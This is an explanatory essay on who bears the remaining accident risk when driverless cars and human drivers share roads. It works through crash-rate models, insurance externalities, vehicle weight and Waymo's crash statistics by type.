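# Who bears the remaining risk when AI agents and humans share the same environment

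## What does it mean for remaining risk to move from one group to another?

AI agents, meaning machines and programs that act without a person directing each step, now share roads, warehouses and markets with people. Companies build some of them, especially driverless taxis, to have fewer accidents than the people they replace, but both the agents and the people around them still have accidents. When safer agents are introduced, total harm can fall while the remaining harm shifts to different people. For example, it may fall on pedestrians instead of passengers, or on the person who watches a machine instead of the person who used to do its job. Researchers in road safety, insurance economics and workplace automation all study this problem, but they mostly use different terms for it.

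At 3:46 one morning in September 2026, a Waymo robotaxi was stopped at a red light in a left-turn lane in Atlanta when a passenger car moved into the lane behind it and hit its rear. A passenger in the robotaxi alleged a moderate injury. Waymo gave this account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces it in the entry *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

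### Cause, injury, payment and blame

"Who bore the risk?" can mean who caused the crash, who was hurt, who pays or who is blamed. According to Waymo, the human driver caused the crash. The robotaxi's passenger, who did nothing to cause it, was hurt. The striking driver's insurer would normally pay, but if that driver has too little insurance, Waymo, the passenger's own insurer or the passenger may have to cover part of the bill. The police, the courts and the public decide who is blamed, and their judgments need not match who caused the crash, who was hurt or who pays.

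Crashes with similar causes can easily harm different people. In June 2026, another Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale, Arizona, when an SUV crossed two lanes at high speed and hit it from behind. The cause was much the same as in Atlanta, but here the person who caused the crash also suffered most from it. According to the filing in The Machine Record, an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries.

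A crash in San Francisco in January 2025 separated all four. An empty Waymo was stopped in traffic when an SUV traveling at extreme speed hit the car behind it. That car struck the Waymo, which spun and hit another car. Someone in one of the other vehicles died. Waymo reported five injured passengers, according to the copy of its report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, while the fire department put the number at seven, according to NBC Bay Area. The victim's family sued the speeding driver for wrongful death, and the driver blames his Tesla, SFist (2025) reported. Prosecutors later charged him with felony vehicular manslaughter, and he pleaded not guilty, according to SF District Attorney's *Honolulu Man Charged with Vehicular Manslaughter in Connection to Fatal Collision* (2025).

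Federal data list this as a fatal crash involving a Waymo, which is correct but does not show what caused it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes rules under which a company must report a crash whether or not it has verified the information or agrees with it. Counts of these reports therefore measure involvement in crashes, not responsibility for them.

An account of who bears the remaining risk should count blame separately from other harms, because a criminal charge can hurt a person far more than a dented car. Phil Koopman, an engineer who works on the safety of automated vehicles, argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that blame should matter very little for safety. He points out that a person killed in a crash is dead whichever driver was at fault, and that in ordinary crashes blame mainly serves to allocate financial responsibility.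 He would rather ask whether the automated car could reasonably have avoided the collision. A car standing at a red light usually could not, but a car that has a green light and sees someone else running the red one perhaps could. That is a good test for engineers who want to prevent the next crash.

Liability is legal responsibility for a harm, usually a duty to compensate the person harmed. It often depends on negligence, which *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) defines as taking less care than a person of ordinary prudence would have taken in the same circumstances.

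### The basic terms

Residual risk is the chance and size of harm that remain after safety measures, including safer agents, are in place. The term comes from risk management. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) traces its use in AI policy to a risk framework from the US standards institute NIST and to Article 9(5) of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to ensure that residual risk is acceptable. Neither text fully defines "acceptable". For van Lier and colleagues, acceptability depends on how much risk remains, who bears it, who had the power to accept it and who can get protection or redress. For example, a system could expose very few people to harm while its workers bear all of the remaining risk.

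A mixed population is an environment in which AI agents and humans act side by side and can harm one another. The standard example is city traffic that includes robotaxis. The counterparty is the other person or vehicle in an accident that involves an AI agent, so in Atlanta it was the car that came from behind. A spillover is a change in risk that people who adopt AI agents cause for people who do not. Some spillovers are beneficial. For example, a cyclist who never rides in a robotaxi benefits if the robotaxis on her street leave her more room than human drivers did. Economists call it an externality when a decision harms someone who had no part in it. Both humans and AI agents can impose externalities in a mixed population. The driver in Atlanta imposed one on a robotaxi passenger, and a robotaxi that stops in a traffic lane and blocks a fire engine imposes one on whoever is waiting for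 the firefighters.

### Level and share

Most confusion comes from mixing up a group's level of harm with its share. The level is the harm per member of the group, such as injuries per 1,000 people per year. The share is the fraction of all harm that falls on the group. For example, an invented town has 10,000 people who travel by car and 2,000 who walk or cycle when robotaxis arrive.

| | Injured car occupants | Injured walkers and cyclists | Total | Walkers' and cyclists' share |
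|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 (8 per 1,000) | 20 (10 per 1,000) | 100 | 20% |
| After, outcome A | 30 (3 per 1,000) | 15 (7.5 per 1,000) | 45 | 33% |
| After, outcome B | 30 (3 per 1,000) | 25 (12.5 per 1,000) | 55 | 45% |

In both outcomes, total harm falls by about half, and pedestrians and cyclists make up a much larger share of the injured. But in outcome A every group is safer than before, and the share of pedestrians and cyclists rises only because car occupants' safety improves more. In outcome B, walking and cycling become more dangerous.

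As long as the groups keep their size, the arithmetic is simple:

new share ÷ old share = (new level ÷ old level) ÷ (new total ÷ old total)

In outcome A, the walkers' level of risk falls to 0.75 of what it was and the total falls to 0.45, so the walkers' share rises from 20% to 33% (20% × 0.75 ÷ 0.45). A group's share rises whenever its own level falls by a smaller proportion than the total. A rising share is therefore weak evidence that anyone is worse off, and anyone claiming that risk has moved onto a group has to show that group's level of risk.

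The level of risk can also be misleading when groups change size. Suppose 10,000 drivers suffer 80 injuries a year, half of them switch to robotaxis, and the 5,000 who keep driving suffer 45. Fewer drivers get hurt, but the level among drivers rises from 8 per 1,000 to 9. The roads may have become more dangerous for them. Or the drivers who switched may have been the cautious ones, at 7 per 1,000, while those who stayed had always been at 9, so the average rose without any increase in anyone's risk.

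The risk that moves to a group should be measured against the risk the same people would have faced otherwise. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener makes this point about asbestos removal, which protects a building's occupants but exposes the workers who do the cleanup. For those workers, he counts the cleanup risk minus the risk of the job they would have held instead. The same subtraction applies to a warehouse worker beside a robot or a driver beside a robotaxi, but it is seldom easy, because nobody observes the risk they would have faced without the robots.

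The unit used to measure harm also matters. Road statistics usually give harm per mile, which works well for comparing two drivers. Koopman prefers deaths per head of population for judging the whole system, because cheap robotaxi rides could add so many miles of travel that people end up no safer even if each mile is safer.

### Why "safer on average" leaves the question open

If total harm falls and the groups keep their size, we can conclude only that at least one group has gained. Koopman and Widen speak of "risk transfer" when net harm falls but harm to some distinguishable group rises against a fair baseline. They quote the researcher Noah Goodall's hypothetical example of an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, a net saving of 900 lives. In a harsher hypothetical from Koopman, well-off robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, the risk to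 poorer pedestrians triples, and total deaths still fall.

Passenger-side airbags are a real case of risk moving from adults to children. Wiener cites NHTSA's 1997 count of 164 lives saved and 32 children killed by the airbags. The airbags were a success on average, but a parent deciding where to seat a six-year-old could not rely on that average. Wiener also shows that such a transfer need not be permanent. Engineers could make the airbags weaker, but this would trade one group against the other by sparing some children and saving fewer adults. Or they could develop an airbag that adjusts to the person in the seat and protects both groups better.

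An average also depends on who is included in it. Koopman and Widen imagine a new automated car with modern safety equipment that drives in fair weather on empty city streets. Its makers compare it with the average human driver, who has a 12-year-old car, also drives in snow and at dusk, and is sometimes drunk. The automated car may well look safer in this comparison. But a sober person with a new car and a short daytime commute differs from that average driver, and would learn rather little from the result about whether to switch.

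### Supervised and driverless cars

Who has the duty to prevent a crash depends on what the machine does and what it leaves to a person. *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering standards body SAE International, sets out the usual scale for this division. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation everywhere), and debates about remaining risk focus mostly on two of them.

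At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed continuously, while the driver watches the road and stays ready to act at any moment. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* summarizes this as "You drive, you monitor." General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited service area or set of conditions, and the people inside are passengers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, describes Waymo's robotaxis as Level 4. At Level 3, which is very rare, the driver may stop supervising but must take over on request. Level 5 does not yet exist.

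Driverless operation means driving with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo calls miles driven this way "rider-only", even when the car is empty. Driverless operation is narrower than Level 4, because a company can put an employee behind the wheel of a Level 4 car during testing.

SAE's levels describe the role that the design expects of a person, regardless of what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and Level 0 in the car park. These engineering definitions do not decide lawsuits, but they do show who is expected to carry out which duties. At Level 2 the whole duty falls on the driver, who may barely need to use their hands or feet.

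Level 2 is one form of partial automation, in which a machine does part of a task and a person must supervise it or do the rest. Warehouses and offices use other forms.

### Four routes

Risk can move between groups when the mix of vehicles they encounter changes. As robotaxis replace human drivers, a cyclist's safety depends more on how well robotaxis detect cyclists. And if robotaxis seldom run into anyone, a larger share of their remaining crashes will be like the one in Atlanta, where somebody ran into the robotaxi.

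People may also take less care because they expect someone or something else to prevent the harm or pay for it, which is called moral hazard. For example, a pedestrian might step off the kerb in front of a robotaxi, trusting it to brake. This habit becomes dangerous when the next car has a human driver.

Insurance can also change who pays for losses without changing who gets hurt. This depends on who leaves the pool, the group of customers whose premiums cover one another's losses. A pool tends to keep its costlier members because they know more about their own risk than the price reflects, which is called adverse selection. If careful drivers find the premium poor value and are the first to give up their cars, the average cost of insuring the remaining drivers rises even though none of them drives any worse.

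The last way risk can move is through the division of tasks and duties. A machine takes over the parts of a job that it can do, and people keep the rest, which may be the awkward lifting, the unusual cases or the monitoring. The person who does a task may be injured doing it, while the person responsible for the work may have to pay or take the blame when something goes wrong. These may be different people. For example, a worker who does the awkward lifting may hurt her back, while a colleague at a screen is held responsible for the robot's mistakes.

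## How does each person's accident risk change as the share of safer agents grows?

When half a town switches to robotaxis, the people who keep driving have the same cars and habits, but the traffic around them changes. Their risk now depends on how often they encounter an AI vehicle and whether that encounter is more or less likely to end in a crash than one between two human drivers.

### A model of encounters

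Di, Chen and Talley (2019), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, sort encounters on the road by who is driving: two humans, a human and an AI, or two AIs. If AI vehicles make up a share p of traffic and vehicles meet at random, the chances of these encounters are (1 − p)², 2p(1 − p) and p². At p = 0.4, 36% of encounters are between two humans, 48% are mixed and 16% are between two AI vehicles. Di and colleagues multiply each chance by the probability that such an encounter ends in a crash, then add the results to get the crash rate for all traffic.

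To see who gains when that total falls, we need a separate rate for each group, including the crashes that involve only one vehicle:

human's crash rate = human solo rate + (1 − p) × human-human rate + p × human-AI rate

AI vehicle's crash rate = AI solo rate + (1 − p) × human-AI rate + p × AI-AI rate

The human-human rate is the number of two-car crashes a human driver would have per million miles if every other car had a human driver. The other two-car rates are defined the same way. The human-AI rate appears in both formulas because every mixed crash involves one vehicle of each kind.

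These formulas depend on strong assumptions. All vehicles drive the same distance, so p is the AI share of both vehicles and miles. Total traffic stays constant, so each AI vehicle replaces a human-driven one. Vehicles mix at random, so every driver is equally likely to meet any other vehicle. Human drivers are all alike and drive the same way whatever is around them.

In an invented town, humans have 1 solo crash per million miles and AI vehicles have 0.1. The rates for crashes between two vehicles are 4 for human-human, 1.6 for human-AI and 0.4 for AI-AI, each multiplied by the other vehicle type's share of traffic. Before any AI vehicles arrive, a human's total rate is 1 + 4 = 5. When AI vehicles make up half the traffic, a human's rate is 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1.6 = 3.8, and an AI vehicle's is 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.1.

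| AI share (p) | Human's rate | AI vehicle's rate | Average of all vehicles | Humans' share of miles | Humans' share of involvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | – | 5.00 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 4.76 | 1.58 | 4.44 | 90% | 96% |
| 0.4 | 4.04 | 1.22 | 2.91 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 3.80 | 1.10 | 2.45 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 2.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 10% | 34% |

An involvement is one vehicle in one crash, so a two-car crash counts as two. When half the vehicles are safer agents (p = 0.5), each human driver is 24% safer than before, but the average vehicle is 51% safer. Humans therefore account for 78% of involvements, although they drive only half the miles.

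The formula for humans also shows when they gain. Compared with a town without AI vehicles, a human's rate changes by

−p × (human-human rate − human-AI rate)

Human drivers become safer as the share of AI vehicles grows whenever the human-AI accident rate is below the human-human rate. The AI solo and AI-AI rates don't affect their risk, so a fleet whose vehicles often hit lamp posts or each other would endanger its own passengers without making human drivers less safe. A cyclist also becomes safer if an AI vehicle is less likely to hit her than the human-driven car it replaced.

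If the condition fails, humans can have more accidents even as the town as a whole has fewer, which is a risk transfer in Koopman and Widen's sense. Suppose AI vehicles brake so abruptly that people keep running into them, and the human-AI rate is 4.5 instead of 1.6. At p = 0.5, a human's accident rate rises from 5 to 5.25, while the average across all vehicles falls from 5 to 3.9.

Real AI fleets are still small enough to allow a fairly direct test of the condition. Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles by June 2026, while Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. Nearly all of a robotaxi's crashes with other vehicles therefore involve human drivers, so its two-car crash rate is close to the human-AI rate, and the rate for ordinary drivers is close to the human-human rate. IIHS found that Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers,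 according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Similarly, the first AI vehicle in the invented town would have a rate of 1.7, or 66% below the human rate. But IIHS's total includes solo crashes, and a fleet could lower that total just by never driving off the road, so the test for human drivers has to use crashes between vehicles. With so few robotaxis on the road, the average American driver's own risk has hardly changed yet.

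### Uneven mixing and changed behaviour

Robotaxis do not mix evenly with other traffic. Waymo's miles come from five metropolitan areas, and within them its cars go where customers want to ride. For an individual driver, p should be the AI share of the vehicles she meets. Suppose the invented town has a centre and a suburb with equal traffic. AI vehicles make up 80% of traffic in the centre and 20% in the suburb, so their share in the whole town is still 50%. A human driver in the centre has a rate of 3.08, a 38% improvement, while one in the suburb has a rate of 4.52, an improvement of about 10%. Most of the remaining human driving is in the suburb, so the average improvement for human drivers is 15% instead of 24%, and it would be zero if they never met AI vehicles.

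Uneven mixing also makes crash rates harder to compare. Human drivers crash more often in dense parts of a city, so a robotaxi fleet that drives mainly downtown would look less safe than it is when compared with a citywide average. Waymo corrects for this by weighting the human benchmark by where its cars drive. Crash rates are also generally higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages.

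Human drivers may also change how they drive. At p = 0.5, all of a human's crash rates would have to rise by about 32% to bring her risk back up from 3.8 to 5. At p = 0.4 the figure is 24%, and at p = 0.1 it is only 5%. The gain is thus easiest to lose early on, when robotaxis are new and have made the roads only slightly safer. In Di and colleagues' simulations, human drivers take less care as their surroundings become safer, but this doesn't establish how real drivers behave.

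### Learning who is dangerous from who hits whom

Human drivers differ greatly in how dangerous they are. *How Dangerous Are Drinking Drivers?* (Levitt and Porter, 2001) measures one such difference. Police records show how many drivers in fatal crashes had been drinking, but not how many drinking drivers were on the road without crashing. A high count in the crash records could therefore mean that drinking drivers are common or that each one is dangerous. Levitt and Porter used a model of random encounters to separate these explanations with data from two-car crashes.

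They assume that drunk and sober drivers meet at random and that a fatal crash happens when either driver makes a fatal error. Suppose there are N drunk drivers for every sober one, and that a drunk driver is θ times as likely to make such an error. Fatal two-car crashes should then occur in these proportions:

two drunk drivers : one of each : two sober drivers = θN² : (θ + 1)N : 1

Squaring the number of mixed crashes and dividing by the product of the other two numbers gives (θ + 1)²/θ. This doesn't depend on N, so we can calculate the relative risk from the crash counts alone. If drunk drivers were no more dangerous than sober ones, the result would be 4. With 100 crashes between two sober drivers, 140 mixed crashes and 13 between two drunk drivers, the result is 140² ÷ (13 × 100), or about 15, which corresponds to θ = 13. (θ = 1/13 gives the same result, so we have to assume that drunk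 drivers are the more dangerous ones.) Mixed crashes are so common in this example because one dangerous driver is enough to cause a crash.

Using American data on fatal crashes from 1983 to 1993, Levitt and Porter estimated that drivers with alcohol in their blood were 7 times as likely as sober drivers to cause a fatal crash, and that legally drunk drivers were 13 times as likely. They estimated that a drunk driver imposes a cost of at least 30 cents per mile on other people. At the arrest rates of the time, making drunk drivers bear that cost would have required a fine of about $8,000 per arrest. *How dangerous are drinking drivers now?* (Dunn and Tefft, 2016) aimed to update the estimate because the data are old. The method also assumes that drunk and sober drivers mix randomly on the road, which is doubtful. If drunk drivers tend to be out at the same hours and on the same roads, they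 meet each other more often than the model expects, and the method underestimates how dangerous they are.

When some drivers switch to robotaxis, how much the remaining drivers gain depends on who switches. In a hypothetical town, half the drivers are careful, with an error rate of 1, and half are careless, with an error rate of 3. AI vehicles have an error rate of 0.2. This example ignores solo crashes and follows Levitt and Porter in treating a driver's two-car crash rate as her own error rate plus the average error rate of the vehicles she meets. A careful driver therefore starts with a crash rate of 1 + 2 = 3. If all the careless drivers switch, the average error rate around her falls from 2 to 0.6, and her crash rate falls by almost half, to 1.6. If the careful drivers switch instead, the average error rate falls only to 1.6, and the crash rate of the remaining careless drivers falls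 from 5 to 4.6. The average crash rate for human drivers then rises from 4 to 4.6 because only careless drivers remain, even though each of them is safer than before.

Adding up error rates also assumes that nobody can avoid a crash that the other driver starts. If that were true in the original example, the human-AI rate would be 2.2, halfway between 4 and 0.4, and human drivers' risk at p = 0.5 would fall by 18% instead of 24%. The figure of 1.6 assumes that AI vehicles also avoid some crashes that humans would have caused. Levitt and Porter's method would therefore underestimate the difference between humans and AI vehicles in the invented town. It would find humans about 4 times as dangerous as AI vehicles, though two humans are 10 times as likely to crash with each other as two AI vehicles are.

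*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) also uses no mileage data, so it cannot give crash rates. It compares the mix of crash types among driverless vehicles with the mix among human drivers. This lets it include every company that files crash reports with NHTSA, even those whose mileage is unknown. But the mix shows only each type's share of crashes, which can grow even as that type becomes rarer.

### What one more car costs everyone else

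In the model so far, each robotaxi replaces a human-driven car. If robotaxis add to existing traffic instead, human drivers encounter more vehicles they could crash into.

Economists call the resulting cost to other people the accident externality from driving. In the 2005 draft of their paper on it, Edlin and Karaca-Mandic begin with a car that runs a red light and hits another that had a green one. Each car suffers damage D. If either driver had taken the subway, the crash would not have happened, so each driver's decision to drive added damage of 2D, even for the driver with the green light. But the two drivers together pay only 2D, or D each on average. Courts can divide the damages according to fault, which encourages people to drive carefully, but no division makes both drivers pay the full 2D.

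Their model gives a driver's expected accident cost as

r = c₁ + c₂D

where D now stands for traffic density, c₁ is the cost of solo crashes and c₂D is the cost of two-car crashes. An extra driver raises D very slightly for everyone, and the small increases add up over a whole state. To measure them, Edlin and Karaca-Mandic followed insurance costs and traffic density in American states from 1987 to 1995. They relied mainly on changes within each state, because dense states may have built safer roads, which would hide the effect in a comparison between states.

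*The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2006) estimates that a typical additional driver in California raised other drivers' combined insurance costs by $1,725 to $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The average Californian driver paid $744 in premiums in 1996, so the cost to others was at least twice the driver's own premium. In North Dakota, which has far less traffic, the estimate in the paper's draft was $10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The California figures have wide margins of error, and they describe a typical driver, so a drunk one would cost others more. They also leave out injuries that insurance does not cover and traffic jams after crashes, so the full cost is probably higher.

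In the invented town, a human who drives a million miles adds 4 crash involvements for other people, and the first AI vehicle to drive that far adds 1.6. Someone who switches to a robotaxi for those miles therefore spares other people 2.4 involvements, a benefit the fare does not reflect. But if robotaxis drove as many miles as people do and nobody gave up driving, traffic would double. Each human driver would then have 1 + 4 + 1.6 = 6.6 crashes per million miles, about a third more than before, even though robotaxis are much safer than human drivers. With these rates, human drivers gain only if each robotaxi mile replaces more than 0.4 miles of human driving, which is the human-AI rate divided by the human-human rate. Koopman is concerned that cheap rides will add miles, which could raise the crash risk even for people who never take one.

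The calculation for doubled traffic probably overstates the risk in a crowded city, since congestion slows cars down. Edlin and Karaca-Mandic cite a 1953 study of freeways in which accidents per mile rose with traffic up to 650 vehicles an hour and then declined. But in their own data, the cost of extra traffic was highest in the densest states.

### Avoiding crashes and surviving them

A car that brakes in time protects its own passengers and the people it would have hit. Other safety features help only the people inside the car, and some harm people outside it.

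Weight is the best-studied example. Monfort explains in *Vehicle size and weight* that when two vehicles collide, the heavier one pushes the lighter one backward, which puts less force on the people in the heavier vehicle and more on those in the lighter one. Tall vehicles are also more dangerous to pedestrians, because they strike the torso or head and tend to throw people into the vehicle's path.

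White (2004), in *The "Arms Race" on American Roads*, estimated that for each fatal crash that the occupants of large vehicles avoid, there are at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people. When a million light trucks (which include SUVs and pickups) replace cars, between 34 and 93 more car occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists die each year. White's 2002 estimate of the ratio was about 2.5, so it depends a good deal on the method, but in both estimates the additional crashes outnumber the avoided ones.

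The 2002 working paper also contains an invented town, which contrasts with the one above. In White's town, 1,000 vehicles have 10 two-car crashes a year. A crash costs $15 if both vehicles are light, $10 if both are heavy and $25 if there is one of each. When every vehicle is light, the total is $150. As people buy heavy vehicles, the total rises to $190 when 40% of vehicles are heavy, and then falls to $100 when all of them are. A town of heavy vehicles is safer than a town of light ones, but a mixed town is more dangerous than either until 80% of its vehicles are heavy, when the total is back to $150. The encounter model with safer AI drivers has no such rise, because a mixed encounter is less dangerous than the human encounter it replaces.

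Anderson and Auffhammer (2014) later measured the effect of weight more directly. In *Pounds That Kill*, they found that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of a death in the struck vehicle by 40–50%. The average chance of a death in a collision in their data was 0.19%, according to NBER's *Vehicle Weight and Automotive Fatalities*, so this increase would raise it to nearly 0.3%. These estimates apply only once a collision has happened. Anderson and Auffhammer think that, if anything, they understate the full effect, since heavy vehicles take longer to stop and may also crash more often. To check whether the result arose because reckless people choose heavy cars, they looked at collisions between vehicles of equal weight and found that heavier pairs were no deadlier. They also point out that making all vehicles lighter might change total deaths little, because much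 of the effect of weight is to shift deaths from one vehicle to the other.

How much risk extra weight transfers to people in other vehicles depends on how heavy the vehicle already is. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) measures driver deaths per million registered vehicle years, where a vehicle year is one vehicle registered for one year. By that measure, adding 500 pounds to a car of below-average weight prevented 17 deaths among its own drivers and added about 1 in the cars they collided with. Adding 500 pounds to a pickup of above-average weight prevented about 1 death and added 7. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) quotes figures that show the same pattern. Per 10,000 crashes, the heaviest 1% of vehicles had 4.1 deaths inside them and 37 in the other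 vehicle, while vehicles of median weight had 6.6 and 5.7. Moving from a median-weight vehicle to one of the heaviest therefore means 2.5 fewer deaths inside it and about 31 more in the other vehicle per 10,000 crashes.

Better design can reduce the harm a vehicle does to others without reducing the protection it gives its occupants. From 2009, carmakers changed the front ends of SUVs and pickups so that they meet the energy-absorbing parts of a car instead of riding over its hood. They also strengthened cars and added side airbags. IIHS found that in 2011–16, people in cars were 90% more likely to die in a crash with an SUV of over 5,000 pounds than in a crash with another car. By 2017–22, the difference had fallen to 20%. Pickups were still nearly twice as deadly as cars to people in the other car.

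An AI vehicle can crash less often but weigh more, especially as many are electric and carry large batteries. The harm to others is the number of crashes multiplied by the harm per crash. In the invented town, an AI vehicle has 60% fewer crashes with human drivers than the human-driven car it replaces. Each remaining crash would have to be 2.5 times as deadly for the people in the other car to cancel that benefit. At Anderson and Auffhammer's rate, this would take a vehicle roughly 2,500 pounds heavier than the one it replaced. If an AI fleet had a smaller advantage in avoiding crashes, a much smaller increase in weight could cancel it.

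### Counting crashes, vehicles and people

The encounter model uses vehicle-level rates, which divide the number of vehicles in crashes by the miles driven. Crash-level rates count crashes instead. In Waymo's example, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. The crash-level rate is 0.5 per 100 miles, because there was one crash in 200 miles, but the vehicle-level rate is 1 per 100 miles, because each car crashed once in 100 miles. In the United States in 2022, police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashes per million miles with the 1.9 figure makes the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is, because nearly all its crashes are with vehicles outside the fleet, whose miles aren't counted.

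A person-level rate counts injured people per mile. For a growing AI fleet, this rate can fall even if nobody becomes safer. Suppose a fleet's vehicles are involved in crashes 100 times per 100 million miles, and each crash injures one person. While the fleet is small, the other vehicle always belongs to somebody else, so 100 crashes injure 100 people, or 1 per million miles. Now suppose the fleet grows until half of its involvements are with its own vehicles. It still has 100 involvements per 100 million miles, but 50 are in crashes with outsiders and the other 50 make up only 25 crashes. These 75 crashes injure 75 people, or 0.75 per million miles. The rate falls by a quarter because, when two of the fleet's vehicles hit each other, one injury is divided by the miles of both.

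One fix is to divide the number of people injured in each crash by the number of vehicles involved, but this gives single-vehicle crashes more weight than multi-vehicle ones. Waymo prefers vehicle-level rates, partly for these reasons and partly because companies report to NHTSA only the worst injury in a crash, not how many people were hurt. These rates suit comparisons between drivers, but Waymo's vehicle-level injury rate counts a crash once whether it hurts a robotaxi passenger, a cyclist or four people in another car, so it cannot measure how the harm is divided among these groups.

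## Who is hurt in the crashes that remain when driverless cars share the road?

Most of what is known about the remaining harm comes from Waymo's cars, because Waymo publishes far more about its crashes than other robotaxi companies. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports about 182 injury crashes over that distance, 82% fewer than the approximately 1,023 that human drivers would have had in the same places. It reports 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 that human drivers would have had.

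A crash counts as an injury crash if a Waymo made contact and anybody inside or outside it was hurt, whoever caused the crash. Waymo's crash data come from the reports it must file with NHTSA. The data for human drivers come from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, excluding freeways, and Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

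### A different mix of crashes

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars have nearly eliminated injury crashes at intersections but only halved front-to-rear ones. In the table, the expected numbers are for human drivers over the same distance, and "all other types" is the total minus the types that Waymo lists separately.

| Type of injury crash | Expected | Waymo | Change | Share of expected | Share of Waymo's |
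|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% | 39% | 8% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% | 17% | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% | 9% | 4% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% | 7% | 1% |
| Side-to-side | 68 | 12 | −82% | 7% | 7% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% | 6% | 5% |
| Secondary (after an earlier collision) | 55 | 23 | −59% | 5% | 13% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% | 4% | 4% |
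| All other types | 54 | 18 | −67% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 1,023 | 182 | −82% | | |

Front-to-rear crashes have risen from a sixth of all crashes to almost half, even though their rate per mile has fallen by about half. Their share rose because other crashes fell faster, the same pattern as outcome A in the first invented town.

In that town, however, the share of pedestrians and cyclists rose. For Waymo, crashes with pedestrians and cyclists have fallen both in number and as a share of the total. This record is very different from that of Koopman's hypothetical fleet, which protects its passengers but kills more pedestrians. The counts are small, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) had already found significant reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists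 after 56.7 million miles, and no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

### Hits from behind

Waymo's front-to-rear figure combines crashes in which its car hit the one in front with crashes in which someone hit the Waymo from behind, so it doesn't show who is imposing risk on whom. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the full version of the IIHS study, separates the two.

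Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 federal crash records from July 2021 to December 2024, covering all companies with Level 4 vehicles. They removed duplicates and records of scraped undercarriages, crashes in parking garages, and cars that a person was driving at the time, which left 736 crashes. The three researchers then read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They kept 159, including the doubtful cases. Of these, 64 involved a Waymo without a driver, over about 50 million miles, and the 68% lower crash rate is based on those 64.

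In traffic with only human drivers, the rate of hitting another vehicle from behind must equal the rate of being hit from behind, because every two-car rear-end crash has one vehicle in each role. For the human drivers in the study, both rates were 0.43 per million miles. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front twice, a rate 91% below the human rate, while other vehicles hit a Waymo from behind 13 times, a rate 40% below it. The 40% estimate is uncertain because its 95% confidence interval, from 65% lower to 3% higher, includes no difference.

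The study also tests the encounter model's condition that other drivers gain only if a robotaxi has fewer crashes with them than the human driver it replaced. Waymo's rate of two-vehicle crashes was 64% lower than the human rate, with an interval from 52% to 72%. The study included only three crashes with cyclists, too few to settle much. Waymo's rate for these was 19% above the human rate, but the interval runs from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer data cover more than five times the mileage and are much more informative about cyclists.

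The two sources give different injury-crash rates for both human drivers and Waymo's cars. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 3.77. Teoh and colleagues did not correct for unreported crashes, and they averaged over whole urban areas, so their San Francisco figure includes Oakland. They also counted fewer Waymo injury crashes, 0.28 per million miles instead of 0.67, because they excluded minor ones. Waymo's cars had an injury-crash rate 81% below the human rate in Teoh and colleagues' analysis and 82% below it in Waymo's. It is reassuring that two such different methods give nearly the same reduction, though both depend on Waymo for the mileage and for the reports of its own crashes.

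Those reports also give some idea of why people hit Waymos from behind. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist read the reports of 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 happened while the Waymo was at a stop sign or a traffic light.
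- 13 happened while it was moving.
- 6 happened while it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle.
- 4 happened after it had stopped for a passenger to get in or out.
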